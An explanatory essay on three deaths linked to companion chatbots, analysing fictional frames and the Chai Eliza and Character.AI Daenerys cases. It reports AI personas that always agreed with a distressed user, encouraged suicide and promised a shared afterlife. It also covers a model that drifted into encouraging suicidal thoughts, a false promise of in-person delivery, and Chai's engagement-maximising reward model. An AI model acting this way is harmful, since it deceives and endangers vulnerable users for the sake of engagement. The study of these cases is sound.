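# Three chatbot deaths and the fictional frame: the Chai, Character.AI and Meta cases

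## How a fictional frame works and how it can fail

Companies offer companion chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play more than for tasks. A companion chatbot usually speaks as a persona, a named character with a manner and often a life story, written in advance by the company or one of its users. The persona's messages contain many claims that are false in the real world, such as that she is at home, that she is blushing, or that she has been thinking of you all day. In most role-play this does no harm, because the user knows that the claims are part of a story. Between 2023 and 2025, three people died after intense exchanges with chatbot personas, and it is hard to tell how far each of them still saw the exchange as a story.

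In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a persona named Eliza on the app Chai. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after months of role-play on Character.AI, much of it with a persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue died after falling on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta persona.

Chat logs cannot establish the sole cause of a death, but they can help show which statements the user took as sincere, which belonged to a story, and who kept the story going. A sincere statement is one that a speaker offers as true of the real world, for the hearer to rely on. An in-story statement is part of a story or role, and its speaker does not vouch for it. The same sentence can be either, and the two are separated by a fictional frame, the shared understanding that the words belong to a story or game and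 make no claim about the real world.

### Why an actor's false line is no lie

An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead says something false, but the audience doesn't feel cheated. To explain why, Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, first sets out four rules for plain assertion. The speaker must vouch for the truth of the statement, be able to give evidence or reasons for it, believe it, and not be telling the hearer something already obvious to both. Searle quotes a *New York Times* reporter on a dispute over property taxes. She is bound by all four rules, so she made a mistake if the officials in her story rejected nothing that day. None of the rules applies to the novelist Iris Murdoch, who made no mistake in opening a book with a lieutenant pottering in a Dublin garden in 1916, even if no such lieutenant ever lived.

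On Searle's account, Murdoch was pretending to make assertions, but without deceiving anyone. This is like pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades, rather than to get past the Secret Service. The pretense works because writer and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments without changing what the words mean. A stage actor goes further than the novelist and pretends to be someone else, acting out that person's statements and promises, with the script as a sort of recipe.

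Searle concluded that nothing in the wording of a text marks it as fiction, which matters a great deal for chat logs. The author's intention to invoke the conventions of fiction is what makes a text pretence. Searle added that fiction would look like lying to a hearer who does not understand those conventions. It must also look like lying to a hearer who understands them but does not know that they apply at that moment.

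Stories are rarely entirely fictional. Searle identifies what a storyteller is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle invented Sherlock Holmes but not Paddington Station, so if Holmes gets there by an impossible route, Conan Doyle has made a mistake. On this reading, the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, is a sincere statement in a novel. Role-play can mix the real and the fictional in the same way at any point. An invented evening can take place at a real address, and a user can express real despair through a character.

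The philosopher García-Carpintero treats some assertions in fiction as indirect, and holds that a speaker who makes an indirect assertion insincerely misleads without lying. If that is right, "it was only a story" may answer a charge of lying but not a charge of misleading.

Searle's account depends on the author's intentions. Kendall Walton's 1990 book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* focuses instead on the game of make-believe and the things people play it with. *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism* (Walton, 2013) defines props as real objects or states of affairs that make something "fictional", meaning true in the make-believe world. In Walton's best-known example, children agree that tree stumps count as bears. A stump in the thicket then makes it true in the game that a bear is there, even if no child has seen the stump.

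Messages on a screen can serve as props in this sense. In *Fictional Resistance and Real Feelings*, Connolly builds on the idea that people who engage with a fiction are also props in it, and asks how real feelings become part of a fictional world. A user who types "I love you" to a persona makes it true in the story that somebody loves the persona, and the user may also mean it.

### One sentence in three situations

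The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) is about how people work out what is going on in a situation, and how others can mislead them about it. Davis (1975), in *Review Symposium*, quotes its definitions of "keying" and "fabrication". In keying, people turn a familiar activity into something "seen by the participants to be something quite else", as when a fight becomes a play-fight or a quarrel becomes an acted scene. Every participant knows it is pretence. In a fabrication, some of the people present deliberately manage the situation so that others form a false belief about what is happening, as in practical jokes and confidence tricks.

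When an actress on stage says "I am waiting for you at home" into a telephone, there is no home and nobody on the line. Everyone in the theatre knows this, and the curtain, the lights and the tickets they paid for are reminders that they are watching a play.

Next, two friends who are writing a romance together by text message use the same line. There is no curtain, so the frame depends only on their agreement. That agreement is fairly reliable, because either friend can stop and ask whether the other really means tonight, and the other will answer out of character.

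Suppose someone sends the line to a man who never agreed to play. He has every reason to read it as an ordinary assertion, and he may well set out. If the sender knows that nobody is waiting and wants him to think otherwise, the message is a fabrication. If it also works against the man's interests, it is what Goffman called an exploitive fabrication, a category Burgard and Schlembach (2013) used to analyse internet fraud in *Frames of Fraud*.

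A fictional frame can also fail without a deceiver, as when the sender sincerely but wrongly believes that both people are playing. Davis lists ambiguity, error and dispute among the things that can break a keyed frame, and gives the example of someone who mistakes the filming of a bank robbery for a real one, though the film crew did not set out to fool anyone. A conversation with a persona can fail in the same way, so a finding that no one tried to deceive the user would not show that the user knew it was a story.

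Nor does a false frame reliably collapse at the first odd detail. Burgard and Schlembach interviewed 30 victims of internet fraud in Austria and describe how people patch up a story that has begun to come apart: they wait another week, since the seller might be on holiday. (They also count theatre as a harmless fabrication. Davis puts plays under keying, which seems the better place for them, given that the audience is in on it.)

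Human players protect a shared pretence by stepping out of it when they need to, for example to ask a question about the real world. The plainest such question is "are you real?" "Yes" is a good answer within the story, where the character is real, but it is false outside the story, and a person who relies on it may get hurt. A considerate partner works out which answer the other person needs. How a chatbot answers depends largely on how the program produces a persona.

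### How a program comes to speak as someone

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. The software draws one word or piece from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) shows how little it takes to turn a language model into a conversation partner. Before the user types anything, the system places a hidden passage at the start of the text. The passage sets the scene as a script would, describes the character and gives a few sample lines. The system adds the user's message as the next speech, and the model continues the script with whatever the character would plausibly say. The software removes speakers' names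 and other script formatting, then shows the user the rest. For the next reply, the model continues from the whole exchange, including the hidden passage.

If the hidden passage describes a lonely woman who adores the user, the most likely next line is one that such a woman would write. The same goes for her answer to "are you real?". Shanahan and colleagues point out that nearly every character who uses the word "I" in the text models learn from is human, with a body and a fear of death. A "yes" from the persona therefore fits the script, and the model can produce it without intending to deceive.

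Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot more to an improviser than to an actor who has learned a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but with a chatbot no object is fixed in advance, and it only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers just as well.

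A persona is similarly loosely defined. The opening description is short, and the conversation soon extends or overwrites it, so a user can steer the character, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a role that its designers never planned. Because the user's messages also shape the story, it is harder to say who kept it going.

They also hold that there is no true voice underneath the role-play, which goes "all the way down". A human actor can step out of the role to answer an out-of-story question, but the same question to a persona produces more script unless the company has trained or instructed the program to drop the character at that point. Companies can do this, but someone has to make that product decision.

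Even the plain, helpful chatbot that people use for work may be a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment that fits it. The researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters. For instance, the friendly and helpful characters talked about crows when a certain trigger appeared. The model's Assistant picked up the habit, though none of the stories mentioned the Assistant.

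*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how firmly a model stays with the Assistant. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. This activity varied mainly along a line from roles close to the Assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to distant ones, such as ghost, bard and, in one model, "romantic". Coding and how-to questions kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures moved it away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until its replies encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers could reduce this effect by holding the internal activity within its normal range.

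The models were general-purpose and the users were simulated, so the numbers don't carry over to a companion product. But a romantic persona presumably starts far from the Assistant, and drift would matter most for users in distress.

### The ELIZA effect, and four meanings of "real"

People credited programs with understanding long before any program could improvise. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s. Its famous DOCTOR script caricatures a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks back into questions. The program only matched patterns in the user's sentence and rearranged them. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum never meant to invent the chatbot and built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret in conversation. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout in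 Weizenbaum's archives, with an early version of DOCTOR, and getting the program running again on an emulated IBM 7094.

Weizenbaum reported that ELIZA users who played along and answered at length felt very much as though they were talking with a sympathetic human being. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) retells the episode and takes from Douglas Hofstadter the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because it talks like a person. The paper grants that the effect has its place, but objects that the plain meaning of what ChatGPT writes can encourage users to misunderstand what it is. The persona in the Belgian case was also called Eliza.

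To say that a user "thought it was real" can mean at least four things, and they come apart.

The user may think that a human is typing. A disclaimer (text in the interface saying that the messages come from an AI or are made up) directly addresses this simple factual error.

A user can accept a label saying that the program is an AI and still conclude that it has feelings, or even that it is in love. Shanahan and colleagues hold that there is "no-one at home" to have the feelings, and warn that a vulnerable user who believes otherwise is open to emotional manipulation. Such a user can find plenty of apparent evidence in the wording of the messages. Marks and colleagues note that Claude, Anthropic's model, produces expressions of joy and distress, although they know of nothing in its training that would directly reward such expressions.

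A user may also believe that the program can do what it says, such as wait at an address or come to the door. This belief doesn't depend on a romance. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver goods "in person", in a navy blazer and a red tie. Users can no longer assume that every such promise is empty, since programs with the right tools can now send email and move money. Shanahan and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, noting that a user who has sent real money to a real account gets little comfort from learning that the program was only playing a role.

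Finally, the user may believe that their own attachment is real, and they are right. Their grief, their longing and the hours they spend talking to the chatbot are real, so a disclaimer that everything is made up is wrong on this point.

### Moved without believing

A user who wept or could not stop writing did not necessarily believe the fiction. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) gives examples of people whose reactions don't match their beliefs. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet up, believe that it will hold, or they would not step on it, yet some of them cling to the side. People hesitate to eat good fudge in the shape of dog faeces even though they know it is fudge. In a case Gendler borrows from Walton, Charles shrieks and grips his chair at a horror film as a green slime oozes towards the camera, though he knows perfectly well that the slime isn't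 real.

Alongside their beliefs, these people have what Gendler calls an "alief", an automatic package of appearance, feeling and readiness to act that something in the surroundings sets off. Alief is not a kind of imagining. In the abstract of a 2007 draft, Gendler calls it more primitive than belief or imagination because it triggers behaviour directly, without needing a real or pretended desire. Applied to chatbots, this suggests that a tender message can set off the same responses as one from a person, even in someone who knows a chatbot sent it.

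Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, disputes the need for a new mental state, arguing that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The dispute matters less here because both sides have to explain why people react, sometimes strongly, to things they would calmly deny.

The idea has limits. Gendler's examples are flinches, hesitations and a hand that reaches for a missing wallet. Charles does not leave the cinema and warn the neighbours. Packing a bag and travelling to meet someone takes planning, and planning draws on what a person thinks is true. Gendler identifies belief by what people say when asked directly, what they would bet on, what they infer from the belief, and how they behave overall. Roughly the same signs are worth looking for in a chat log and the testimony around it.

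### What to ask of a chat log

Anyone who reads the records of the three cases can put four questions to each statement that matters.

1. Who produced it? The words may come from the user, from the model, from whoever wrote the persona's description, or from the company, which writes the disclaimers.
2. How did the product present it? The same sentence reads differently under a cartoon portrait, under a label that says "AI", and in an app where the user's relatives also write.
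3. What does the evidence show that the user took it for? It helps to say which of the four meanings of "real" is in play.
4. Who could have marked the boundary? This might be the user, the company through its training or its interface, or a relative who knew about the chats.

The answers will often be partial because the logs are incomplete. Families or their lawyers released much of what the public has seen of these conversations, and they chose passages to warn others or to support a claim. There's nothing improper in that, but the passages are likely to be the worst ones, and the dull stretches in which a fictional frame formed or weakened may be missing. The hidden description of the persona is usually missing too.

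Some of the gaps come from the technology. Where an app lets users regenerate a reply, a log may contain only the version the user kept, which is one path through what Shanahan and colleagues describe as a branching tree of possible conversations. To tell whether a program is making things up or repeating something fixed in its training, they propose asking it the same question many times and seeing how much the answers vary, which nobody can do with a printout.

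An excerpt can show that a sentence appeared on the screen, but not whether a disclaimer appeared above it, whether the persona gave a straight answer at another time, or how the user understood the sentence.

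## 2023: the Belgian man and Chai's Eliza

Only a few excerpts of the Belgian man's conversations with the chatbot are public. Most come from one newspaper article, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be* (28 March 2023). La Libre interviewed the man's widow for two hours and read the conversations, which the family had found on his computer and phone after his death. It gave the couple the pseudonyms Pierre and Claire. Claire wanted to shield their two young children from the press and kept the date of his death vague.

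### Six weeks

Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a health researcher. By Claire's account, all was well until about two years before, when he became anxious about the climate. He had begun a doctorate, but his latest publication disappointed him, and he put the thesis aside to read about global warming with his usual thoroughness. He drew away from his family and became very religious. During a bad period about a year earlier, long before he found the app, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe anything.

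He started writing to Eliza six weeks before he died. The conversation began rationally, with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology might do about them. Soon he was writing morning and evening, and Claire compares the chatbot to a drug. La Libre found that Eliza's replies almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him.

Claire is convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agrees. They knew him, and nobody else who has written about the case did. But they are judging what would otherwise have happened, and his anxiety, isolation and earlier crisis all predated his use of the app.

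### An app with many Elizas

Chai let users choose a character to chat with. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) lists some of those available that March, including "possessive girlfriend" and "rockstar boyfriend". Users could also create their own by writing a first message, some facts for the character to remember and a prompt to shape new conversations. The default persona was named Eliza, and searching for that name brought up several user-made Elizas with different personalities. Pierre may have talked to any of them, so either Chai or another user could have written the hidden description behind his Eliza.

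All these characters ran on a language model that Chai had adapted from GPT-J, an open-source model from EleutherAI. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had done all the work of making it "more emotional, fun and engaging". His statement is strong evidence that Chai was responsible for Eliza's manner, though it doesn't settle who was responsible for each sentence.

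In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, Lovens (2023) asked Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI specialist who had brought the family and the newspaper together, whether a person could have been typing the chatbot's messages. Phrases like "Oh, God no…" and "Work sucks" had made her suspect that somebody was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She then learned that Chai's rules did not let the makers of a persona write messages live, so she claimed only that they could paste in scraps of human dialogue and choose traits such as jealous, controlling or loving. A more mundane explanation for the phrases is that Chai had trained its model on novels, where such dialogue is common.

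### Four statements from the log

The remark about Pierre's family is the hardest to interpret. He had written that he worried about what would become of his wife and children, and the chatbot replied, "They are dead." He could easily check that this was false, so he is unlikely to have taken it literally. But he was worried about the future and expected the climate to collapse, so he could have read the line as a prophecy, or as a way of telling him that they were lost whatever he did. He could also have read it as a line from a disaster novel. La Libre does not print his answer, which is the only thing that might show how he took it. A human friend who sent that message would have had to explain it at once. Claire could have contradicted it, but she didn't read the conversations until after he died.

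Eliza came closest to professing love when it told Pierre, "I feel that you love me more than her," meaning Claire, but this was a claim about Pierre's feelings. Any jealous lover in a romance could say it, and Chai offered a chatbot called "possessive girlfriend," so such talk can't have surprised anyone at the company. Yet Pierre knew best whether the claim was true, and knowing that Eliza was a program gave him no reason to doubt it. He had only to look at how he spent his evenings to suspect that it was right. A disclaimer that the messages were made up would not have answered the claim.

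Pierre himself made the third statement. According to Claire, he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would agree to take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. Vice reports that he asked whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself. The difference matters because a character in a tragedy can make a grand offer, but a man who first asks whether the other party will keep its side of the bargain seems to want an answer he can act on. If he did ask, his question was plainly out-of-story, and any "yes" from the model was worthless. La Libre did not publish the reply. Belga's *We will live as one in heaven*, a news agency summary of the article, adds only that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him from acting on his suicidal thoughts.

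Eliza also told Pierre: "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." La Libre quotes this straight after a message that Eliza would stay with him "forever", without saying what Pierre had written just before. *In AI We (Don’t) Trust*, a Markup newsletter that retells the case from La Libre's reporting, presents the sentence as a response to his suicidal thoughts. That may be the true order, but La Libre's article doesn't establish it. The order matters because a sentence that would be a romantic cliché after a declaration of love becomes an invitation to suicide when it answers a man who has written that he wants to die.

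Pierre's religion makes the promise even harder to treat as part of a story. Believers sincerely hold that paradise exists, and Pierre could not have found out, by looking it up or by waiting, that Eliza would not be there.

### He knew it was a program

Pierre told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot from an American start-up, a virtual avatar, and told her not to worry. Chai's slogan was "Chat with AI bots". There is no sign that he thought a woman was typing, but the evidence suggests he was mistaken about what the program could do.

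The best support for this comes from the last exchange. Pierre wrote that he had been suicidal once before, after receiving what he considered a sign from Eliza. When asked what the sign was, he answered, "A verse from the Bible." No chatbot can arrange for a man to come across a Bible verse, so if he meant what he wrote, he believed Eliza could influence events well outside their chat.

What he said away from the screen points in the same direction. He had told Claire that he saw no human solution to global warming and that he put all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. This was a husband talking to his wife, with no persona to play up to. (La Libre also writes that he got the conviction through Eliza. Claire's account puts his hopes for AI earlier, in which case the chatbot fed a belief that he already had.)

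Pierre expected machines to do what people could not, so knowing that Eliza was a program may have raised his opinion of it, whereas most people would expect less of a program. He would have learned nothing new from an "AI" label, and would have found it encouraging.

The first of two serious difficulties with this reading is that nearly all the direct evidence comes from the chat, where the user may be role-playing too. Pierre's last request was for a hug, and Eliza replied "Certainly." Players often type and accept hugs in written role-play, so he may still have been capable of make-believe at the very end. Or he may have meant a hug in the afterlife, since De Ketelaere mentions another passage in which Eliza's messages told him to separate his mind from his body.

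The other difficulty is Pierre's mental health. Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish broadcaster VRT, had known of the case for weeks before the article appeared. He and his colleagues asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or took medication. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and VRT did not take part in the interview. The family had good reason to want privacy, but the answers matter for understanding the case. A man in a psychosis may find signs in Bible verses, or in anything else, without a chatbot's help. If Pierre was psychotic, the fact that he took a persona's promises as sincere explains little. Verheyden also pointed out that the paper had printed a very small part of six weeks of conversation.

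The reading that he knew Eliza was a program but believed in its powers still fits more of the public evidence than the alternatives. It accounts for his calm explanation to Claire, the sign and the bargain.

### No story to step out of

Judging by the excerpts, Pierre began with questions about the real world and wanted them answered, unlike a user who chooses a scene by opening a chat with "rockstar boyfriend". Claire says that at some point the relationship moved into a "mystical register". Nobody seems to have proposed a game before that, and nothing marked the change.

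If so, there was probably never a fictional frame for Pierre to lose sight of. The two friends in the earlier example, who write a romance by text message, can stop and go back to being friends. Pierre had no earlier relationship with Eliza to go back to, since the earnest talk about the climate and the talk about paradise came from the same chatbot in the same window.

It is hard to call this a fabrication in Goffman's sense either, because a fabrication needs someone to stage it, and only De Ketelaere's suspicion suggests that anyone did. Some of Eliza's messages do look like the work of a deceiver. De Ketelaere objected especially to the claim that Eliza remembered earlier conversations, which she called a lie because a chatbot does not remember. That is too strong, since the program works from the recent text of the chat and any facts its maker has stored. She is right about anything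 outside that text and those facts, and a user who reads "I remember" cannot tell whether the program still has what it claims to remember.

Chai left unclear whether its chatbots were meant as fiction. Rialan told the newspaper De Standaard that the bots "are meant as friends". His co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice about a model that users "can love". The company's researchers described chatbots that act as "friends, mentors or fictional characters". Only the last of these is plainly fiction, and people rely on what friends and mentors tell them.

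### Training for a longer conversation

In the same month as La Libre's article, Chai's research team explained how it kept people talking in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The team started with GPT-J and trained it further on novels and other literature. They had tried training on ordinary dialogue, but it made the replies "bland and uninteresting".

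They then trained a second, smaller model to score replies. At each turn the main model drafts several candidates, normally four, and the app shows the user the one with the highest score. The score is an estimated probability:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the candidate reply, $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages so far, $r_{1:i-1}$ are the earlier replies, and $y_i = 1$ means that the reply was engaging. Paying people to judge millions of replies would have cost too much, so the team inferred the labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, every reply counts as engaging except the last one in the conversation, which the user didn't answer. Another version marks a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to get a different one. The training data came from a collection of 50 million partial conversations.

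The first rule counts a reply as a success if it keeps a desperate man typing and as a failure if it gets him to put down his phone and wake his wife. The label doesn't record why he stayed. The second rule also penalizes unwelcome replies, since people press the button when they don't like what they read. Irvine and colleagues don't make these points about users in distress; their stated aim was entertainment.

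The method worked. In a thirty-day A/B test, Chai gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or one with a scoring model, and compared the results:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
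| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Other tests lengthened conversations further, by up to 70 per cent according to the abstract. The paper still has the placeholder "X%" where some results should be, but the direction of the results is clear enough. The longest conversations did not bring the most people back, which is a little surprising.

It is uncertain whether any of this shaped Pierre's Eliza. Chai's timeline dates the release of the four-candidate system to March 2023, and Pierre died some weeks before the article of 28 March, so he may have died before it. But Chai had run tests on groups of users before the release, and he may have been in one of them. Even without any scoring, a language model tends to continue in the spirit of what the user has written, which could explain much of the agreement that La Libre noticed. The commercial pressure existed in any case, since the app gave users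 70 free messages a day and kept urging them to subscribe for €14 a month.

Chai still aimed to prolong chats after the news from Belgium. The company says that in May 2023 it deployed a model it had trained to "decrease the probability a chat session ends".

### The crisis notice

De Standaard tested the app by making a persona called Shirley and writing to it as a depressed person. Some replies were cheering, but later ones encouraged suicide, and no alert appeared. The paper sent Rialan a screenshot. He answered that Chai had never intended to hurt people and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a picture of a new warning, which The Markup quotes as "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

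Beauchamp told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature after it heard of the death. In a sample he supplied, a user asks a persona named Emiko about suicide. The company's hotline notice appears, but Emiko still replies in character, "It's pretty bad if you ask me." Such a notice might have reached Pierre, but it would not have contradicted Eliza's promises to him.

Even with the notice in place, Vice's reporters got very harmful material from the app when they explicitly asked it to help a user die. In 2024, Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of the Italian data protection authority, created a companion on Chai and told it he was tired of living. By his account, its replies encouraged suicidal intent. These were short tests by people looking for failures, and none reproduced six weeks with one persona. But they make it unlikely that the problem lay only in one badly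 written Eliza persona.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later required Chai to describe its safeguards for July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. In the same document, Chai states that a separate model answered such messages with "resources and de-escalation". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and eSafety did not run its own technical tests. Chai counted 6.5 staff as responsible for safety, including engineers who spent up to 40 per cent of their time on it.

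Chai also told the regulator that it deliberately avoided sentiment analysis, software that estimates whether a text is positive or negative in tone, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". This objection has some merit, because the software would flag a sad scene in a story. Chai said that it classified the user's intent instead. But that raises a similar problem, because a program would have to work out whether Pierre meant his offer. Chai had described its bots as friends in 2023, and was now citing fiction as a reason not to monitor its users' mood.

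Chai's business has grown a great deal since Pierre used the app. The company says it began a training project in November 2025 to increase revenue and screen time. From March 2026, Australians had to pay to chat. In a press release of 12 July 2026, Chai (2026) reported annual revenue of over $100 million and announced that the app was going through Apple's App Store review. Beauchamp called the latest version the safest the company had released.

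### The Belgian response

Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the family and called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously". In a statement quoted by Belga, he said that he wanted first to identify who was responsible, and that content publishers could not avoid their own responsibilities by using an algorithm. He set up a working group to examine the European Union's draft AI Act.

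De Ketelaere wanted the Act to move such chatbots from the "acceptable risk" class to "high risk" or "unacceptable". She told Lovens that the exchange should have stopped, or at least produced a warning, as soon as the word suicide came up. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, told the newspaper Le Soir that the case showed an emotional dependence so strong that it led the father to suicide. He also saw a lack of safeguards in the conversation history. That history is much stronger evidence for the lack of safeguards than for the cause of the man's death.

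In August 2023 the Safe AI Companion Collective, whose members included De Ketelaere, complained about Chai to Belgium's data protection authority and its economy ministry. Belgian authorities opened an investigation in July 2024 after a complaint from Dewitte. No ruling on the death itself is publicly known. The collective's complaints concerned weak age checks, a lack of transparency and the handling of personal data, so the authorities could decide against Chai on every point without examining the promises in Eliza's messages to Pierre.

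## 2024: Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III started with a fictional frame, which the Belgian man seems never to have had. On Character.AI, an app full of invented characters, he settled on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones* and wrote to her under names that would suit her family. Ten months later he was writing in a private journal that he would go to Westeros, the continent where much of the series takes place, and that she was waiting for him.

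Most of what the public knows about those months comes through his mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer. After his death she got into his account, recovered some of the chats and found the journal in his bedroom. She filed her complaint against the company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), on 22 October 2024. The next day, Roose (2024) told the story in the *New York Times* article *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?* A year later, Barron (2025) published more of the chats in the newspaper's magazine, in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*.

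A second amended complaint on 1 July 2025 added Sewell's father as a plaintiff. MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025) reports that it gave more detail about the app's technical design and about Google, which the suit accuses of aiding the company. The parents sued for wrongful death, negligence and defective design, among other claims. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* lists a settlement as pending in February 2026, so the parents' factual claims remain allegations.

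### April 2023 to February 2024

Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. It was then rated for ages 12 and over. He tried several personas, including a teacher and a "therapist". Some of the chats were sexual, although Garcia's lawyers allege that he had mentioned his age in them.

By the summer he was writing mostly to the Daenerys chatbot, which he called Dany. Roose reports that he sent it updates on his life dozens of times a day. Some of their chats were romantic or sexual, but in others it acted as a friend who listened, gave advice and "rarely broke character".

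Over the same months he withdrew to his room and gave up basketball. At the end of August he fell asleep in class after a long session on the app, and his school gave him his first demerit. In late 2023 he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version with a card his parents topped up for school snacks. His parents had his passcode and went through his social media, but nobody had told them to look for Character.AI. A therapist saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app either, and recommended that he spend less time on social media.

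The complaint attributes this decline to Character.AI. The timing fits, but a boy who is getting worse for other reasons may also spend more time with a chatbot, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Roose reports that Sewell was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, and cautions that adolescent mental health problems rarely have a single cause.

On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell talked back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. His mother thought he was coping. She learned only later that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. The following Wednesday, he found the phone and exchanged a few more messages with the Daenerys character. He died by suicide that evening.

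Garcia first thought of her son's behavior as an addiction. After months of reading his chats and journal, she told Barron that he had been "grieving someone in his mind" and that she had unknowingly cut him off from a companion by taking his phone.

### Who wrote Daenerys's lines

Anyone can make a character on Character.AI by filling in a form. According to the complaint, the form has fields for a name, a picture, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a "definition". The definition can hold any text, but people mostly use it for sample dialogue, with a name and a colon before each speech. Shanahan and colleagues describe a hidden passage at the top of the script, and on Character.AI users write that passage in a web form. The greeting opens the chat, and the app shows the name of the person who wrote it beside it. The company's model generates everything the character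 says after that. The person who made the character can see how many people have used it but cannot read their conversations.

Users can also describe themselves. Sewell played as Aegon, Daenero and Jaeden Targaryen, sharing Daenerys's family name. Only the company knows how much such a description affects the replies, but if it went into the script, the model was continuing a scene between two fictional people from the start.

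Character.AI told Roose that a user had made the Daenerys persona, without permission from HBO, the network behind the series. It didn't name the user. In a court brief of September 2025, which Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, attached to her statement to the US Senate, her own lawyers write that Sewell "created characters" that produced sexual messages and encouraged suicide. The brief doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether Daenerys was one. It would matter if she was, because a boy who had typed in her description himself had the best possible evidence that she was invented. (Novelists know this about their characters and still grieve for them.)

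Garcia's lawyers argue that a character's description hardly matters because the company's model overrides it. In June 2024, they had a tester pose as a 13-year-old and build three characters. "Beth Dutton" was supposed never to kiss anyone but did so after a few exchanges. "Maggie Lawson" was supposed to hate telling stories but told one on request. "Clean Talker" was supposed never to swear but listed swear words when the tester asked.

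These tests are good evidence that a user's instructions did not bind the model, but weaker evidence that the instructions had no effect, since Clean Talker was more reluctant when the tester opened a new chat and asked again. The lawyers also accept that a recognisable name can shape a character's replies. The name "Daenerys Targaryen" presumably led the model to draw on much of what it had learned about her from its training text, whatever the form contained.

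Sewell also wrote some of Daenerys's lines. The app lets users replace a character's reply with their own words, and then marks the message "edited". When Roose asked, the company reviewed the account and said that some of the more sexual and graphic replies had been edited, presumably by Sewell, but that most of the messages he received had not. The complaint acknowledges the "edited" marks in some chats and notes that the family can't see the original replies, which only the company can see.

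An edited reply is poor evidence of what the model produced. But if Sewell edited Daenerys's lines, he was treating the chat as something he was writing, because people don't rewrite a letter from someone they love and then take the new version as that person's word. His edits would also have become part of the story, since the model's next reply built on them.

Setzer didn't have to write the story alone, though. In another of the lawyers' tests, which turned sexual, the tester typed 80 words and the model generated 4,135.

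### "Everything Characters say is made up!"

Each chat carried the disclaimer "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Roose writes that it appeared above the conversation, while Barron writes that it was in small type at the bottom of the screen. The layout may have changed, or differed between devices. Garcia's lawyers say the notice was deliberately hard to see.

The disclaimer did at least state directly that what the characters said was made up, and no comparable statement from Chai in early 2023 has come to light. But it didn't mention AI, so it didn't rule out that a person was playing the character, as an actor does on stage.

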